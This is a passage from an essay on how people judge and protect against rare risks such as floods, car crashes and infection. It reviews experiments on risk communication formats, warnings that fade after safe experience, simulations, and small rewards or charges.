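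Broad bracketing can also correct a clear mistake. In a 2017 experiment that Chaudhry and her colleagues describe, Elizabeth Webb and Suzanne Shu offered people a choice between losing $4 and playing a gamble 50 times. Each play lost either $0.10 or, one time in ten, $0.50. Fifty plays would lose at least $5, so nobody should prefer the gamble. People chose the sure loss more often when they saw the distribution of total losses. The distribution is also more informative than a single cumulative figure. For a 1% yearly flood risk over 50 years, it shows a 60% chance of no flood, 31% of one, 8% of two and 1% of three or more.

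In another flood-insurance trial, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021, *Risk communication nudges and flood insurance demand*) showed homeowners cumulative flood probabilities online, alone or together with pictures of the risk. None of the methods significantly changed average demand for insurance. The messages generally raised demand among younger homeowners and those more concerned about climate change, and lowered it among older homeowners and those less concerned.

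Some of this may be sensible, since a long horizon matters less to someone who expects to move in a few years. Participants in the American experiments knew that they would play repeatedly, so a figure covering many rounds was relevant to all of them. But it is harder to explain why concern about climate change should reverse the effect of an accurate probability. If the message had mainly corrected people's beliefs about flooding, its effect should have depended on how wrong those beliefs had been.

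### Frequencies, grids, ladders and familiar risks

A probability can also appear as a frequency, such as 1 home in 100. An icon grid shows the frequency as a picture, such as 100 small houses with one coloured in. A risk ladder lists hazards in order of likelihood, so people can see where an unfamiliar one ranks.

Many people recalled the seat-belt figure of one in three after a month, which suggests that frequencies are easy to remember. But everyone in that trial who received the risk message heard it in this form, so we can't tell whether a percentage would have worked as well. Grids and ladders had no significant average effect on demand in the trial by Robinson and colleagues. A picture could still help people understand a risk without changing average demand. To find out, researchers would need to check whether demand follows the size of the risk more closely when people see the picture.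 Very small risks are also hard to show on a grid. A grid of 100 houses can't show a chance of 1 in 1,000, and a grid of 1,000 with one house coloured in may look much like a grid with none.

To test whether people could tell small probabilities apart, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, gave them the odds of a serious accident at a chemical plant and examined whether comparisons with other risks, such as deaths in car accidents, helped them judge how safe different plants were. People could distinguish between low probabilities only with fairly rich context. They needed comparison scenarios at known points on the probability scale that brought to mind their own feelings about risk.

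The researchers explain this by evaluability, which is how easily someone can tell whether a number is large or small. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a million both sound tiny. By the 1978 estimates, an American's chance of dying in a car was about 1 in 4,400 a year. The first risk is a little less than half of that, and the second is less than 1/200 of it. A comparison like this should make people more worried about the first plant than about the second, and it may reassure people who were too worried before. Of these formats, it has the strongest case for improving understanding and not just increasing caution. However, judging a plant's safety correctly is easier than acting on the judgement. The choice of comparison also matters, because an official who compared the plant only with lightning would leave a different impression from one who compared it only with driving.

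Emotional messages can change how much people are willing to pay without improving their understanding. *Comparing the effects of behaviorally informed interventions on flood insurance demand* (Bradt, 2019) tested an emotional message, an informational message and a short training in statistics in a survey of 331 people. Those who received the emotional message were willing to pay about $21 a month more for flood insurance than those who received the training, and those who received the informational message about $11 more. An extra $21 a month is $252 a year, the expected loss from a 1% yearly chance of $25,200 in damage.

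Bradt concludes that the messages were more effective than the training, but that holds only if the goal is to raise demand. If the training helped people understand the odds, the extra $21 could reflect excessive worry. If it taught them little, the messages may have brought their payments closer to what insurance was worth to them. The payments were also hypothetical.

Wharton's *Leveraging Behavioral Science to Close the Flood Insurance Gap* advises policymakers to state flood risks over longer periods and to add salient examples, because both increase how much attention people pay to the risk. This could help people who treat a 1% risk as zero because it falls below their threshold of concern, but it could also lead people who already overestimate the risk to overestimate it even more.

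Insurers could also combine rare risks in one policy, so that the chance of making a claim is high enough to notice. But Robinson and Botzen studied homeowners in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in *Can we nudge insurance demand by bundling natural disaster risks*, and found higher demand for insuring risks separately. Naming each danger may make it easier to imagine. In a 1993 experiment by Eric Johnson and colleagues, people were willing to pay more for insurance that covered hospital stays for "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covered them "for any reason". The second policy covers at least as much as the first, so the more vivid wording moved people away from their informed preferences.

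### Why warnings lose force after safe experience

People who take a risk seriously when they first hear about it may later stop protecting themselves. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which made the radio less attractive to thieves. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) reports that most of them stopped detaching the panel after two weeks.

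These drivers had already shown that they cared about theft by paying for the radio. But they only had to buy it once, and they had to remove the panel every time they parked. Each time they left it in place and nothing happened, they had saved a little effort. Slovic and colleagues had described the same process for seat belts. On a safe trip, a driver without a belt is rewarded with a little saved effort, while a driver wearing one gets only inconvenience. At the risk the researchers estimated, more than 99% of people would get through a year of 800 trips without a disabling injury.

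This can happen even when people remember and believe the warning. Plonsky and colleagues cite evidence that workers often neglect protective gear even when they overestimate the danger. Similarly, in laboratory studies, people can overestimate the chance of a rare outcome and still choose as if it were unlikely.

Repeating a warning may keep people worried. Right after the lifetime message in the 1982 trial, the share of people who had become more concerned about being hurt in a car exceeded the share who had become less concerned by about 21 percentage points. A month later, the difference was about 2 points among people who had heard the message once and 34 points among those who had kept hearing it. Concern had fallen below its starting level among people who received no message, so a single message may have prevented some of that decline even though it did not produce a lasting increase.

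More frightening warnings may not work. Slovic and his colleagues argued that graphic descriptions of accidents would fail unless they also made accidents seem more likely. They cited an earlier review suggesting that people may think a very severe consequence is less likely than a mild one. Vivid accounts did make students willing to pay more to remove arsenic from drinking water. But those students answered only once, while a driver has to decide about a seat belt several times a day.

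Warnings should therefore work best when they influence a single decision that provides lasting protection, such as buying a car with air bags. Drivers who buckle up only reluctantly might still vote for a law that makes them do it. In the 1978 study, a larger share of people supported compulsory protection than said they expected to wear their belts more often. Such a law can reflect an informed preference that people struggle to act on each day, but it also binds those who really prefer to take the risk.

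### Letting people see the rare event

If people neglect an outcome because they have never seen it, a simulation could show it to them. Someone considering flood insurance might watch what happens to an imaginary house over many years. The simulation would have to be long, since at a yearly risk of 1%, ten simulated years contain no flood 90% of the time. Showing 100 houses over 30 years would be more useful, since about 26 of them would flood at least once. A designer could also set the number of floods to match the risk instead of leaving it to chance.

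A laboratory experiment gives this approach some support. Aydogan and Gao's participants drew every ball from an urn and then showed no clear bias at probabilities of 5% and 10%, but a clear bias at 20%. But drawing 20 balls is much easier than taking in thousands of simulated years, and the experiment did not test whether people protected themselves better afterwards.

Showing a single disaster is less reliable. In some experiments by Chaudhry and her colleagues, participants, insured or not, saw a loss at a time the researchers had chosen. In the first experiment, people became less likely to choose protection right after a loss in round 4, but more likely right after a loss in round 11. In the flood-prone areas, uninsured people tended to buy insurance after the flood and insured people tended to drop it. Everyone knew the odds, so one flood gave them no reason to change their minds.

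The staged losses also misrepresented the risk. At a 1% chance per round, only 14% of people would normally see a loss within 15 rounds. A simulation that always includes a flood gives people experience they lack, but it makes floods seem more common than they are. More complete information can have the opposite effect because it includes all the times when nothing happened. Ben Newell and colleagues reported in 2016 that information about rare disasters can increase risk-taking. Whether that brings people closer to their informed preferences depends on how worried they were before.

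### Making the safe choice better most of the time

An authority can change the ordinary results instead of trying to make people notice the rare loss. Suppose a regulator wants people to stop playing gamble L, with its 1% chance of losing 150, and can either charge 2 for every play or fine players 200 on a random 1% of plays. Both add 2 to the average cost of a play. Someone who decides by recalling five past plays would always refuse L with the regular charge, because every play would lose money. With the rare fine, they would still accept it about 90% of the time, compared with 95% with no penalty.

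A regular small reward for safer behaviour should work in the same way. Plonsky and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments with 312 people, using a game modelled on a pandemic. Groups of four played for 60 rounds in the first experiment and 20 in the second. Players knew all the odds, and after each round they saw what every option would have paid. The options had neutral labels, so opinions about the pandemic could not affect their choices.

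| Option | Usual result | Average if no other player is reckless | Average if another player is reckless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reckless | +1 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Responsible | 0 | 0 | −1.20 |
| App | +2 | −0.10 | −1.34 |

The reckless option had a 2% chance of losing 60, which stood for an infection or a similar disaster. If any player chose it, those who had chosen another option faced the same 2% chance. The app option stood for a health app that usually saves its user time. It had a 10% chance of losing 19, which stood for a setback such as being sent into quarantine. Some groups could choose only between the reckless and responsible options, while others could also choose the app.

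| Choice | Experiment 1, without app | Experiment 1, with app | Experiment 2, without app | Experiment 2, with app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reckless | 91% | 16% | 74% | 14% |
| Responsible | 9% | 22% | 26% | 25% |
| App | not offered | 62% | not offered | 61% |

In the second experiment, groups without the app had a duplicate of one of the other buttons, so everyone had three buttons. The large drop in reckless choices therefore can't have come from adding a button. The app's share of choices stayed close to 60% throughout both experiments, so people did not learn to avoid it. Without the app, reckless choices became more common as the game went on.

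Whatever the other players did, being responsible gave a better average outcome than the app, with less risk. The finding is what one would expect from people who choose whichever option is usually better. It doesn't fit expected utility for a risk-averse person, or prospect theory, since someone who overweighted the 10% chance of losing 19 would have liked the app even less.

The design reduced infections, with the median group's rate of disasters falling from 1.48% to 0.83% in the first experiment. But the players probably did no better. If they chose independently at the rates in the table, the average player would lose about 0.52 points per round with the app and 0.31 without it in the first experiment, and about 0.48 and 0.47 in the second. The app reduced the number of large losses but added many losses of 19. In a real pandemic, fewer infections also benefit people outside the group,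 which could justify the players' extra losses. Still, the players had moved from one usually pleasant option to another without coming to appreciate the rare loss.

A better design would attach the small reward to the responsible choice. Plonsky and his colleagues suggest letting people who use a health app enter buildings faster than those who have to fill in a form. They also report that in an Israeli nursing home during the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of employees using a contact-tracing app more than tripled once the app began to save them a little time each day. The share stayed high for at least four weeks, which is longer than the drivers kept detaching their radio panels. However, the test covered only one workplace, and other things may have changed during the pandemic.

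Small rewards and penalties can keep working as people gain experience, because they give people a reason to keep avoiding a risk even on days when nothing goes wrong. They work whether or not people understand the risk, so they can also deter people who understand it and want to take it. If the rare loss in L were 50 instead of 150, the gamble would gain 0.49 per play on average, and some well-informed people would want to play it, but a charge of 2 per play would still stop them. The method can bring choices closer to informed preferences only if whoever sets the charge has judged the rare loss correctly.
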